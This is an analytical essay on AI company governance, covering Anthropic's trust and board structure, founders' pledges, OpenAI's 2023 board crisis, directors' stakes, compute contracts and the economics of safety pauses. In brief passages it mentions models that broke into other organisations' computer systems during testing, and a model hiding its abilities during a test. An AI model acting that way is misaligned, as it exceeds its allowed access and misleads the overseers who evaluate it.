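People also doubt that the founders will follow through. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Giving away $16 billion takes a lot of work, and a founder can easily put it off while looking for better causes. A donor-advised fund would let the founder transfer the shares quickly, but the fund could take years to pass the money on.

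The founders' record gives some reason to think they will keep their pledges. Three of them joined a group that encourages giving long before they had billions to give. All seven have let Anthropic put the 80% figure in a document that investors and reporters will read closely for years, and abandoning it would damage their reputations with staff and the public. Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate, gave away most of his fortune before he died, so people this rich do sometimes keep their word. It still seems more likely than not that some of the seven will give less, or later, than people now expect.

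Large gifts could also weaken outside criticism of Anthropic. The Cornell researcher Sarah Wolfolds told AFP that nonprofits tend to change their programmes to match the available funding. Many of the founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that favours AI safety among other causes, so some of the money will probably go to groups that study or criticise AI companies. If those groups hope for Anthropic shares, they will have a financial reason to want the company to succeed and to avoid offending its leaders. The pledge might then reduce the founders' conflict of interest but create one for the people best qualified to challenge them.

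The New Indian Express reported that Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, suggested giving the shares directly to the public instead. That would stop the founders from choosing which groups to support and spread the wealth more widely. But it would also give millions of people with a few shares each a small reason to want a higher share price, and they would be unlikely to read a model's safety tests.

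The first of the founders' remaining shares may become transferable around May 2027, and outsiders will then be able to see whether the founders start giving. An irrevocable transfer would be much better evidence than another statement of intent. Under the 2% rule, a founder could make one without losing a vote in Founder LLC, so wanting to keep control is not a good excuse for delay.

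## Overseers who hold no financial stake

A company can also let its leaders keep their shares and give power over those leaders to trustees who own none. These trustees lose no money when a delay lowers the company's value. They also don't spend their working week making the company's case to customers and investors, so they should be less prone to the bias that Moore and colleagues found even in agents paid a flat fee.

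Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives an economic argument for overseers with no financial stake. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the costs it imposes on them, but the general public has no contract with it and can't charge it for the risk of an accident. Shareholders have the sole right to elect, remove and sue directors. Anthropic therefore wanted some of its directors to also answer to someone other than shareholders.

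### OpenAI's rules for directors

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, it announced two rules for the nonprofit's board. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the new company at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI gave decisions about payouts to investors and employees as an example.

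On a board of six with two shareholders, the other four would decide any vote that involved such a conflict. But somebody had to judge which votes did. Nearly every major release affects investors' money and might affect safety, so a strict reading of the rule would have kept directors with stakes out of most important decisions, while a loose reading would have kept them out only of votes on payouts. The rule also covered only stakes in OpenAI, so Altman could vote despite his investments in companies that did business with it.

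Since its reorganisation in October 2025, OpenAI has relied more on directors' legal duties. It agreed the reorganisation's terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

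The foundation's safety and security committee can require precautions, up to halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. He sat on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he could attend its meetings. On paper, the committee has more direct power over releases than Anthropic's trustees do.

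The foundation's and the company's boards overlapped almost completely at the time of the reorganisation. Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, and Altman sat on both. The terms gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board, counting the committee's chair. Two is still a small number, and the other foundation directors are supervising a board they belong to.

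The foundation itself also has a financial stake, even if its directors don't profit from it personally. It received about 26% of OpenAI, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, so a 5% fall in the company's value would have cost it $6.5 billion. Directors who care about what that money could do for charity may feel the loss much as a founder with a sincere giving pledge would.

A duty to consider only the mission is hard to check from outside. A director who wants to release a model early can sincerely argue that the mission depends on OpenAI staying ahead of less careful rivals. The duty rules out one bad reason for releasing early, but the same director might make the same decision for a permitted reason.

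### From the trustees to a decision at Anthropic

Anthropic formed its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, but its first investment documents, from 2021, already provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would not elect a director until 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe how the later version works. They were the company's lawyers on the project, so their account is well informed but hardly neutral.

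The trust exists to serve a purpose, the same one as Anthropic's, and has no named beneficiaries. Its five trustees influence the company in steps:

1. The trustees choose their successors. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search, and since then the sitting trustees have elected new ones, for one-year terms. They must consult the chief executive and the directors about appointments, but they don't have to follow the advice.
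2. The trustees vote the Class T share, which lets them elect and remove certain directors. They could fill one of five board seats at first, then two, and then three from November 2024.
3. The directors can replace the chief executive or tell the company to delay a release.

The prospectus gives Anthropic's trustees no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit pointed out. They receive advance notice of some major board actions, but that notice doesn't let them block those actions. If they disagreed with a release planned for next week, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them very quickly. Anthropic never meant the trust to work at that speed. It expected the trustees to leave ordinary commercial decisions alone and make sure that leaders had good reasons to test models for catastrophic risks rather than rush them to market.

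Anthropic's trustees own no stock in the company, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). The Class T shares carried only a very small financial claim when Morley and colleagues wrote about them. The trust now holds a single share with no economic rights, which the trustees can't sell, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

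"Financially disinterested" has a narrow meaning, though. All five initial trustees led nonprofits, including the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Evidence Action. A trustee who runs a charity might reasonably hope for some of the money that Anthropic's founders and staff plan to give away. There is no evidence that this has influenced any trustee. A simple rule could address it by barring gifts from Anthropic's founders to organisations that a trustee leads.

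### The seventh seat

Anthropic's board now has seven seats. The trustees elect three directors on their own, and the other shareholders elect three more, in votes that the founders can win with their Class F share. The trustees nominate the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that person's appointment or removal. Head Topics reports that the founders are expected to control the committee.

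The seventh seat matters most in a serious dispute. Suppose the trustees conclude that the company must remove the chief executive or hold back a model he wants to release. Either decision needs four votes, and the trustees and the founders can each fill three seats with people who side with them. If the seventh director sides with the founders, the trustees can't remove that director without the committee's consent. If the seat is empty, the vote is three to three, and a tied motion normally fails.

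The founders can't install an ally in the seat either, because only the trustees can make the nomination. But a deadlock helps whoever is happy for the company to carry on as it is, which would usually include a sitting chief executive with a release planned.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied Anthropic's structure, told the New York Times, in the report The Irish Times republished, that the changes "watered down" the trust without fundamentally changing how Anthropic is governed. That seems right for ordinary times, when trustees and founders agree. It understates how much the changes would matter in a conflict between them, because trustees who can be sure of only three of the seven directors do not control the board.

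Anthropic made these changes late. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of the seven drafts of the prospectus, found no founders' share in the first draft, which left control with the trust. A later amendment added the Class F share. Anthropic could have protected the founders from new shareholders without giving a committee that includes a founder a say over one of the trustees' directors.

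That founder is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. Companies listed on Nasdaq normally need an independent nominating committee, but "controlled companies" are exempt. A Reuters report on KSL attributes Anthropic's exemption to the trust's power over the board. If so, a safeguard meant to limit the founders has allowed one of them to help choose the directors who supervise her. The Legal 500 instead links the exemption to the founders' share, which Anthropic arranged to issue just before the offering so that the company would qualify from the first day of trading.

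### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic described the trust from the start as an experiment and included a "failsafe". The trustees could agree on changes with the shareholders or, in the early years, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow over time because Anthropic expected to have less need to adjust the design as the stakes rose.

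AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks what AI companies do about safety, argued that the trust might be powerless because a supermajority of shareholders could strip the trustees of their authority. Anthropic had not said how large a supermajority was required, and a few investors such as Amazon and Google might have held enough shares to reach it. Even if shareholders never used this power, trustees who knew about it might avoid annoying them. The blog also objected to the secrecy, reasoning that Anthropic would have published the terms if they had looked good.

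Some of the terms became public in 2024. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported that changing the trust's powers required approval from the shareholders and at least 75% of the board, which meant four directors on a board of five. Once the trustees had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to agree to any change. This protection was much stronger than the blog had feared, as long as the directors elected by the trustees stayed loyal to the trust.

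By the time of the listing, several of the blog's questions had answers.

| Question | Position at the listing |
| --- | --- |
| Had the trustees elected anyone? | Yes. Their first director joined the board in May 2024. |
| Do they choose a majority of the board? | They nominate four of seven directors, but one needs the nominating committee's consent. |
| Could Amazon and Google overrule them? | Probably not. Their Class N shares generally carry no vote. |
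| Can anyone overrule them? | Yes. The founders can if employees support them, on thezvi's reading. |
| Would they defy the shareholders or the founders? | No publicly known case has tested this. |

The power to overrule the trustees has therefore moved from outside investors to people inside the company. This is better for safety in one respect, because an investment fund has less reason than Anthropic's staff to care about the mission. But the trustees are supposed to oversee the founders, and they would be easiest to overrule when the founders were wrong and had convinced their staff that they were right.

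Employees, who have large paper gains, are also an uncertain check. Many joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI, so they might refuse to help the founders remove a safeguard. But they might equally see the trustees as outsiders about to damage the company for no good reason.

thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once most of the founders have left and their special votes have expired. KSL reported that the directors would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile buyer's takeover of the board. But thezvi thinks the trust will take control long after Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world. If that's right, the trustees will get their full power after the release decisions that most need an independent check.

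### What Anthropic's directors own

The trustees hold no shares, but the directors who vote on company business are allowed to hold them, and do. Financial Express reported the holdings below, which are valued at the offer price of $83 a share.

| Director | Own holding | Value | Other interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reed Hastings | 9,410 shares | $0.8 million | A donor-advised fund he set up may buy up to $300 million |
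| Chris Liddell | 9,410 shares | $0.8 million | He and his wife may buy up to $3 million through a trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | 176,050 shares | $14.6 million | None listed |
| Yasmin Razavi | None | $0 | Partner at Spark Capital, whose funds own Anthropic shares |

In its 2023 description of the trust, Anthropic listed paying directors in shares among the ordinary practices that push them to put shareholders first. Hastings and Liddell both hold restricted stock units, which turn into shares over time, so Anthropic has kept one of the incentives that it created the trust to counteract.

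Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is a billionaire, so his own shares are a trivial amount to him. A 5% fall in the price would cost him about $39,000. The same fall would cost his donor-advised fund $15 million if it bought the full $300 million of shares. Charities would bear that loss rather than Hastings, but he might still mind it a good deal. The prospectus disclosed only a non-binding expression of interest in the purchase. Still, it would have been better if Hastings, as the company's lead independent director, had not sought a stake hundreds of times larger than his own, even for charity.

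Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, would own about $3.8 million of shares if he and his wife bought everything they proposed. A 5% fall in the share price would cost them roughly $190,000. That is probably too little to sway someone with his career, but he chose to increase his exposure after joining the board. He also sits on its safety and risk committee. The only other member KSL named is Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, who has the largest personal stake of the four directors in the table. If Anthropic wanted one committee whose members owned no shares, the safety and risk committee would be the obvious choice.

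Razavi's personal total of zero shares is misleading because the prospectus leaves out the Spark funds' shares, which she formally disclaims owning. As a partner, she probably shares in the funds' profits, so she may have more to gain from Anthropic's success than the directors who own shares directly. This isn't improper, since investors want a representative on the board, but it means that a list of directors' shares can leave out the largest interest.

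At least five directors on Anthropic's seven-seat board own shares, including the two Amodeis. OpenAI's 2019 rule would have forbidden such a majority. Anthropic relies on trustees without a stake to choose directors who have one, and on the threat of removal to deter those directors from making self-interested decisions.

### What it costs to be disinterested

Someone with no stake in a company also gains no money from supervising it well. Jensen and Meckling's argument about careless managers applies to overseers too. Reading hundreds of pages of safety tests is hard work, and a trustee who skips it loses no money. Most people who take the job presumably care about doing it properly, but then the arrangement depends on their conscience, much as a leader's equity waiver depends on the leader's.

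Trustees also know less than the people they oversee. Under the arrangement that Morley and colleagues describe, they can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse to protect customers' confidential information, or when a request would involve clearly unreasonable expense or effort. These exceptions are sensible. The main difficulty is that a trustee has to know a worrying test result exists before asking to see it, and the staff who could mention it work for the chief executive.

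Independent expertise would help the trust, which may have lost some. TIME reported that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher and one of the first five trustees, resigned in 2024 before he took a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body," according to thezvi. One current trustee, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, knows a great deal about running an institution under pressure, but probably not much about whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test.

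One-year terms make this dependence worse. Morley and colleagues present them as a form of accountability, because trustees face regular review by their peers. But short terms also make it easy to drop a difficult trustee without giving a reason. The chief executive has no vote, but the trustees must hear his views. Longer, non-renewable terms would give trustees less reason to stay in favor with each other or with management.

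Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that public benefit law would make it harder for shareholders to win a lawsuit against the board for putting safety ahead of profit. But he called the law "a flexibility, not a mandate", and knew of no way for the public to sue a board that ignored the mission. Similarly, the company and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough can go to court to enforce the trust's terms, but people who might be harmed by a model can't, even though the trustees are there partly for their sake.

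Overseers who own no shares may also get little support from shareholders. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers before the company's listing, but few of the managers asked about its governance, according to The Irish Times. They may have studied the trust and judged it harmless to profits, or they may not have thought about it. Neither explanation suggests that they would support trustees who wanted to delay an expensive release. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, pressure from investors and staff who held equity helped reverse the decision.

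Ben & Jerry's shows what can happen when a company's owner and the board protecting its mission permanently fall out. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever responded the next year by selling the Israeli business to its local licensee, which continued sales in the territory. The independent board sued and said that Unilever had stopped paying the board's directors. A federal judge refused to block the arrangement, and the two sides later settled.

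The board had a contract and a clear mission, but Unilever owned the business and controlled the money. Anthropic's trustees are in a stronger position because they elect directors of the company itself, and those directors can refuse to sell a business or release a product. But the trustees would need a fourth vote to be sure of winning, and the founders have a say in who casts it.

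## Staff, investors and rivals: pressures a leader's waiver does not remove

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, OpenAI's directors in 2023 could remove the chief executive without anyone else's consent. They dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November, and he had his job back by the following Wednesday. Many of the people who forced the board to reinstate him held equity in OpenAI, but he and most of the directors who dismissed him did not.

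### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board had six members, including Altman and Brockman. The other four voted to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The outsiders owned no part of OpenAI, in line with its rule that only a minority of directors could hold a stake. Sutskever did have a stake, so the directors who removed Altman were not all disinterested.

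The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered both men jobs, and then offered to hire any employee who followed them at matching pay. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the Microsoft jobs unless the directors brought Altman back and resigned. Sutskever signed it too, three days after Altman's dismissal. When Altman returned, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed.

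Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. At that valuation, an employee with a 0.01% stake had about $8.6 million on paper and could have lost most of it if the company collapsed. TIME attributed Altman's return to a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff with valuable equity. This identifies who applied the pressure, but people who own shares can also act for reasons other than money.

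Microsoft's offer complicates the financial explanation. If Microsoft had fully replaced what employees would lose, they would have had little financial reason to insist on saving OpenAI. But nobody had seen detailed terms, and some employees told Business Insider the next month that they had never wanted to work at Microsoft. Threatening to leave still made financial sense for employees who hoped to stay, because if the board gave in, the share sale could go ahead, which it did a few months later.

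Toner said on *The TED AI Show* in 2024 that employees heard the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned immediately. She said some were about to make a lot of money from the share sale, others loved their team or didn't want to lose their jobs, and some were afraid to oppose Altman. Toner is hardly neutral, but her account deserves some weight because it would have suited her to blame money alone.

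The board also explained itself badly. Employees complained in their letter that the directors had provided no written evidence despite many requests, and had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A charity created to make AI safe could defend that position, but it was bound to frighten people whose work and savings were in the company. Employees also signed without the testimony from Toner, Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, which Musk's lawyers could use by 2026 to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

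Sutskever had a stake in OpenAI and changed sides. He testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, Reuters (2026) reported, so his stake didn't stop him from deciding to act. At the trial he still defended his part in the dismissal, but said of OpenAI, "I didn't want it to be destroyed", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. That would explain why he signed the letter, but someone worried about his shares might say the same thing, and he may not have been able to separate the two concerns himself.

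Money probably made the revolt bigger and faster, but the directors' poor explanation seems to have mattered more, because it left employees with nothing to weigh against their loyalty, fears and shares. If the directors had published specific evidence on the first day, perhaps a third of the staff would have hesitated, or perhaps almost none.

The dismissal is also weaker evidence about safety decisions than people sometimes assume. OpenAI's 2024 summary of an outside law firm's review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Holding back one model for three months would threaten employees' wealth much less than removing a popular chief executive without explanation. But any director who considers overruling management now knows that the last attempt failed.

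### What Altman's colleagues own

Musk's lawsuit made some of the stakes in OpenAI public. Brockman testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026) reported Sutskever's estimate of his stake. Employees together held about 25% of the shares, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, an account of the same trial. The table uses OpenAI's $852 billion valuation at the time.

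| Holder | Approximate stake | Paper loss if OpenAI's value falls 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altman | No direct equity | Almost nothing directly |
| Sutskever, who left in 2024 | $7 billion | $350 million |
| Brockman | $30 billion | $1.5 billion |
| All employees, presumably including Brockman | $213 billion | $10.7 billion |

Even if Altman had taken the 7% stake that OpenAI reportedly discussed in 2024, employees together would have owned more than three times as much. An individual engineer has little say over a release, but the staff showed in 2023 that they could defeat the board when nearly all of them agreed. They would probably be more divided over a safety delay, since some joined OpenAI because they worried about AI.

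Brockman's private notes are unusually direct evidence of how an executive thought about money. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" in a September 2017 entry about getting away from Musk. The judge quoted the entry when she sent the case to trial. Later that autumn, after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, Brockman wrote that the assurance would prove to be a lie if they turned OpenAI into a company three months later.

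Brockman's private notes are better evidence of his motives than testimony in front of a jury, although he wrote them more than a year before OpenAI first had equity, and they concern how to structure and fund the organisation. They show that he wanted to be rich, among other things, but they don't show that money has changed any decision about releasing a model. When Musk's lawyer asked whether such a large stake breached his duty to humanity, Brockman said no and added that OpenAI had created the best-resourced nonprofit in history (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI valued the nonprofit's holding at about $200 billion.

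If Altman wanted to delay a model for safety reasons, he would have to persuade colleagues like Brockman, who would lose far more money from the delay than he would. He might well succeed, since he is their boss and has a great deal of influence over them, but his own lack of equity wouldn't reduce their losses.

### Contracts that bind the next leader too

How cautious a leader can be also depends on what the company has already promised to pay. Anthropic ran short of computing power in late 2025 and had to limit free use of its products and raise some prices. It then signed dozens of contracts with cloud companies, chipmakers and former cryptocurrency miners, according to Muppidi and Huang in *Future in motion*. Tom Brown, one of the seven founders, is in charge of computing and had led its earlier deals with Amazon and Google. The founders therefore took on these obligations themselves,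 but the contracts would bind a new chief executive equally.

News reports in the autumn of 2026 gave totals from $450 billion to about $900 billion. They differ mainly because they count different things.

| Reported total | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| About $450 billion | Cloud agreements in a draft prospectus |
| Over $600 billion | The same, plus about $160 billion of chip leases through Broadcom |
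| About $750 billion | The same, plus up to $150 billion of deals still under negotiation |
| About $800 billion | Outside estimates from the October prospectus, including spending that isn't certain |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchase and lease obligations on 10 November |

The first three totals come from the Wall Street Journal's reading of the draft, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* and thezvi each put the total at roughly $800 billion. Larger contracts can explain much of the increase from $750 billion. Between the September draft and late October, Anthropic's maximum possible payment to Musk's SpaceX rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion, and its minimum payment to Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion.

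Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* gives a separate figure of $518 billion, which covers six partners. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom account for about $414 billion of it, or 80%. Anthropic told investors that 80% was also the share it couldn't cancel or would have to pay for even if it didn't use the capacity.

The November total runs to 2045, and $451.6 billion of it falls before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That figure is close to the $450 billion of cloud agreements only by coincidence. Anthropic left out another $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that it expects to receive between 2028 and 2031, which would take the total past $1 trillion.

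About $213.8 billion of these commitments was not firm when the total stood at $895.4 billion, because it depended on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and permits, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Anthropic can end the SpaceX deal on 90 days' notice from March 2027. TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* reports that it can also end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a smaller cloud company that failed to secure a site in time, though Anthropic says it doesn't currently intend to. The remaining $680 billion or so, about three-quarters of the total, would be hard to escape.

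The contracts with Google and Amazon set minimum spending commitments, and if Anthropic spends less, it pays them the difference. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that the minimums owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year. The three companies still have to deliver the capacity, and Anthropic can cancel any block that Microsoft fails to provide, but a decision to slow down doesn't give it the right to cancel.

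### What a pause would cost Anthropic

A company loses more from a fall in sales when its costs are fixed. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion on computing. Suppose that holding back a model cut a quarter's revenue by 20%, or $3.4 billion. If the computing bill fell in proportion, Anthropic would save $2.0 billion and be $1.4 billion worse off. If it still had to pay the whole bill, it would be $3.4 billion worse off. In either case, the company's loss would be the same if the founders had already given away all their shares.

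Anthropic could afford a loss of that size, so a pause of a few months would be expensive but wouldn't threaten its survival. At the end of September it had about $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit. By Sean's calculation, that was roughly twice what it owed under these contracts over the following year. It has since raised more money in its stock-market listing.

A much longer pause might make it hard for Anthropic to pay for its computing contracts. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers have delivered the capacity. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, annualized, is $68 billion, so it would have to grow by about half to cover those five alone. EconoTimes reported that Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so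 that it can still pay if demand disappoints. That leaves some room for caution, but he said it before Anthropic signed many of these contracts, and a plan for weak demand may not also allow for a long pause.

Fixed costs are a good reason to expect a company to be reluctant to withdraw a popular product, but a weaker reason to expect it to be reluctant to pause training. Less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. Customers wanted more computing power than Anthropic could provide. If it stopped training a model for safety reasons, it could use some of those chips to serve customers, and its revenue might even rise for a while. It would lose revenue later if customers left for a rival's better model.

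Some of Anthropic's funding also depends on growth:

- Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of its chip rent with notes, a form of debt, that it issues to Broadcom at 9% interest. If it misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, which would cost up to $1.7 billion a year more, and Broadcom may be able to exchange the notes for shares at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. At that discount, $42 billion of notes would buy about $49 billion of shares, at the other shareholders' expense.
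- Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, Rijo reports.
- Amazon has agreed to lend up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

The founders' voting control doesn't protect them from pressure Amazon could apply as a supplier and lender. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also bring in customers, and 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through them. There is no evidence that any of the three has used this position to oppose a safety measure. But a chief executive who wanted to slow down would have to consider how these companies would respond, even after giving away shares.

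### If a less careful company takes the lead

AI companies often argue that slowing down would be pointless or even harmful, because a less careful rival would take the lead. The argument doesn't depend on the speaker's finances, so a chief executive without shares can make it as sincerely as one with billions of dollars at stake.

Falling behind rivals can hurt a lab commercially. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that having the best model on the market for longer brings a clear economic advantage, while more time for testing gives more confidence that a model is safe. Customers seem to respond quickly to quality. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, and thezvi attributes part of the slowdown to weaker models at Anthropic and a strong one from OpenAI. But 47% in three months is still fast growth, so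 a lab can evidently survive falling a little behind for one quarter.

Whether restraint backfires depends on how likely the company is to lose its lead, and how much worse the rival would be. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it releases a model now, and a pause would cut that to 0.6%. If the pause lets a rival take the lead, the chance of a catastrophe becomes 2%. Let *q* be the probability that this happens. The total risk after a pause is:

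(1 − *q*) × 0.6% + *q* × 2%

This equals 1% when *q* is about 29%. If a pause has a 20% chance of losing the lead, the total risk is 0.88% and the company should pause. If the chance is 50%, the risk is 1.3% and it should not. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones nearly this precisely.

The argument is suspiciously convenient for people who profit from speed. A leader only has to overestimate *q* a little, or think slightly too badly of a rival, to conclude that releasing the model is the responsible choice. As in the bias experiments, people can make this error without a financial motive. Altman would have little direct financial reason to make it, but he has told the story of OpenAI's mission for a decade, and to avoid it he would have to believe that another company might carry out that mission better.

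Every company can also believe it is the careful one. Brockman testified that OpenAI's nonprofit mission had given it "moral high ground" over competitors such as Google DeepMind, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to do things differently. These companies can't each be more careful than the others, so some of them must be wrong when they use that belief to justify speed.

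An argument can be correct even when the people who make it profit from it, so a better test is whether they support measures that would remove the problem, such as rules that slow every company at once. Amodei has called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of AI development. thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will independently choose to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also notes that Anthropic tells investors it expects to lose to rivals unless it gets AI to help build better AI.

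That position is consistent, because if a unilateral pause would make things worse, the right policy is to ask for a joint one. But Anthropic gives up little by asking while rivals are unlikely to agree, and outsiders can't tell from the request alone what it would do if they agreed. Supporting a specific law that would delay its own next model would be stronger evidence that it is willing to slow down.

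In a 2024 Economist article reported by TIME, Toner and McCauley concluded from their time on OpenAI's board that self-regulation becomes unenforceable without external oversight, especially under the pressure of "immense profit incentives". They lost a fight with Altman, which may incline them to see the system as hopeless. But rules that apply to every company would address the fear of a less careful rival, which a leader cannot do through any decision about their own shares.

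### Employees who gave up money

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems became more powerful. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. The New York Times put his equity at about $1.7 million, and he said it made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

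In May 2024 Vox reported the terms of these agreements. Altman said he was embarrassed and that he hadn't known about the threat to employees' equity. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. Kokotajlo kept his shares, but when he refused to sign, he didn't know that he would.

His refusal helped change a rule for hundreds of people within weeks, although he had no votes and no seat on the board. It worked partly because the rule was hard to defend in public and easy to drop. It didn't delay a model or change OpenAI's safety policy. The change still has some value for safety, because former employees who can speak freely are among the few people who can tell outsiders what happens inside a lab. OpenAI had been using equity to keep people quiet, which shows that equity can affect what people say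 as well as their judgement.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September 2026, before he had worked there long enough for his equity to vest. NDTV reported that he left with a warning that AI could kill all humans. Unlike Kokotajlo, he gave up the shares, so it is hard to accuse him of talking about danger to promote a company he partly owns. Giving them up is also good evidence that he means what he says.

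His departure had no visible effect on Anthropic's plans. The company released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, later that month and listed its shares in November. He may have influenced lawmakers or other researchers in ways that are hard to trace, but he made no specific demand that Anthropic could easily meet, whereas Kokotajlo had in effect made one.

Leaving also has a downside for safety. An employee who resigns can no longer argue against a release from the inside, and the colleagues who stay are probably, on average, less worried or more attached to their shares. If the most cautious people keep leaving, a chief executive who later wants to slow down will have fewer allies on the staff.

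## What the companies' safety decisions show

If personal stakes drive safety decisions, leaders with less money at risk should give up more for safety. Several leaders faced similar choices in 2026, after models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems during testing. Their stakes range from almost nothing to hundreds of billions of dollars, so comparing their decisions is a rough test of the idea at AI companies.

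### What each leader has at stake

The table counts shares only. The third column shows how much each leader gains when the company's value rises by $1,000.

| Leader | Company | Gain per $1,000 | Share of votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Almost nothing | None as a direct shareholder |
| Each Anthropic founder | Anthropic | About $13 | 1.6%, plus one of seven votes on how to cast a further 50.1% |
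| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | About $130 | About 61% |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, which owns xAI | About $420 | About 82% |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind, part of Alphabet | Not public, probably well under $1 | Negligible |

Musk owned about 42% of SpaceX in April, before it listed on the stock market, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026). A May filing showed that he held 12.3% of the ordinary shares and 93.6% of a class with ten votes per share, according to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026). Those figures imply that he held about half of all the shares, though such counts can include shares that an executive hasn't yet earned. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, put his voting power after the listing at about 82.4%.

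SpaceX paid Musk $54,080 in 2025, according to *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* (Wang, 2026). That is less than Altman's salary, so a tiny salary is little evidence of the size of a leader's stake. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto* reports that Musk will receive another billion shares if SpaceX puts a million people on Mars. Dario Amodei earned nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and option awards, according to The Straits Times. That is about a thousandth of the value of his existing shares.

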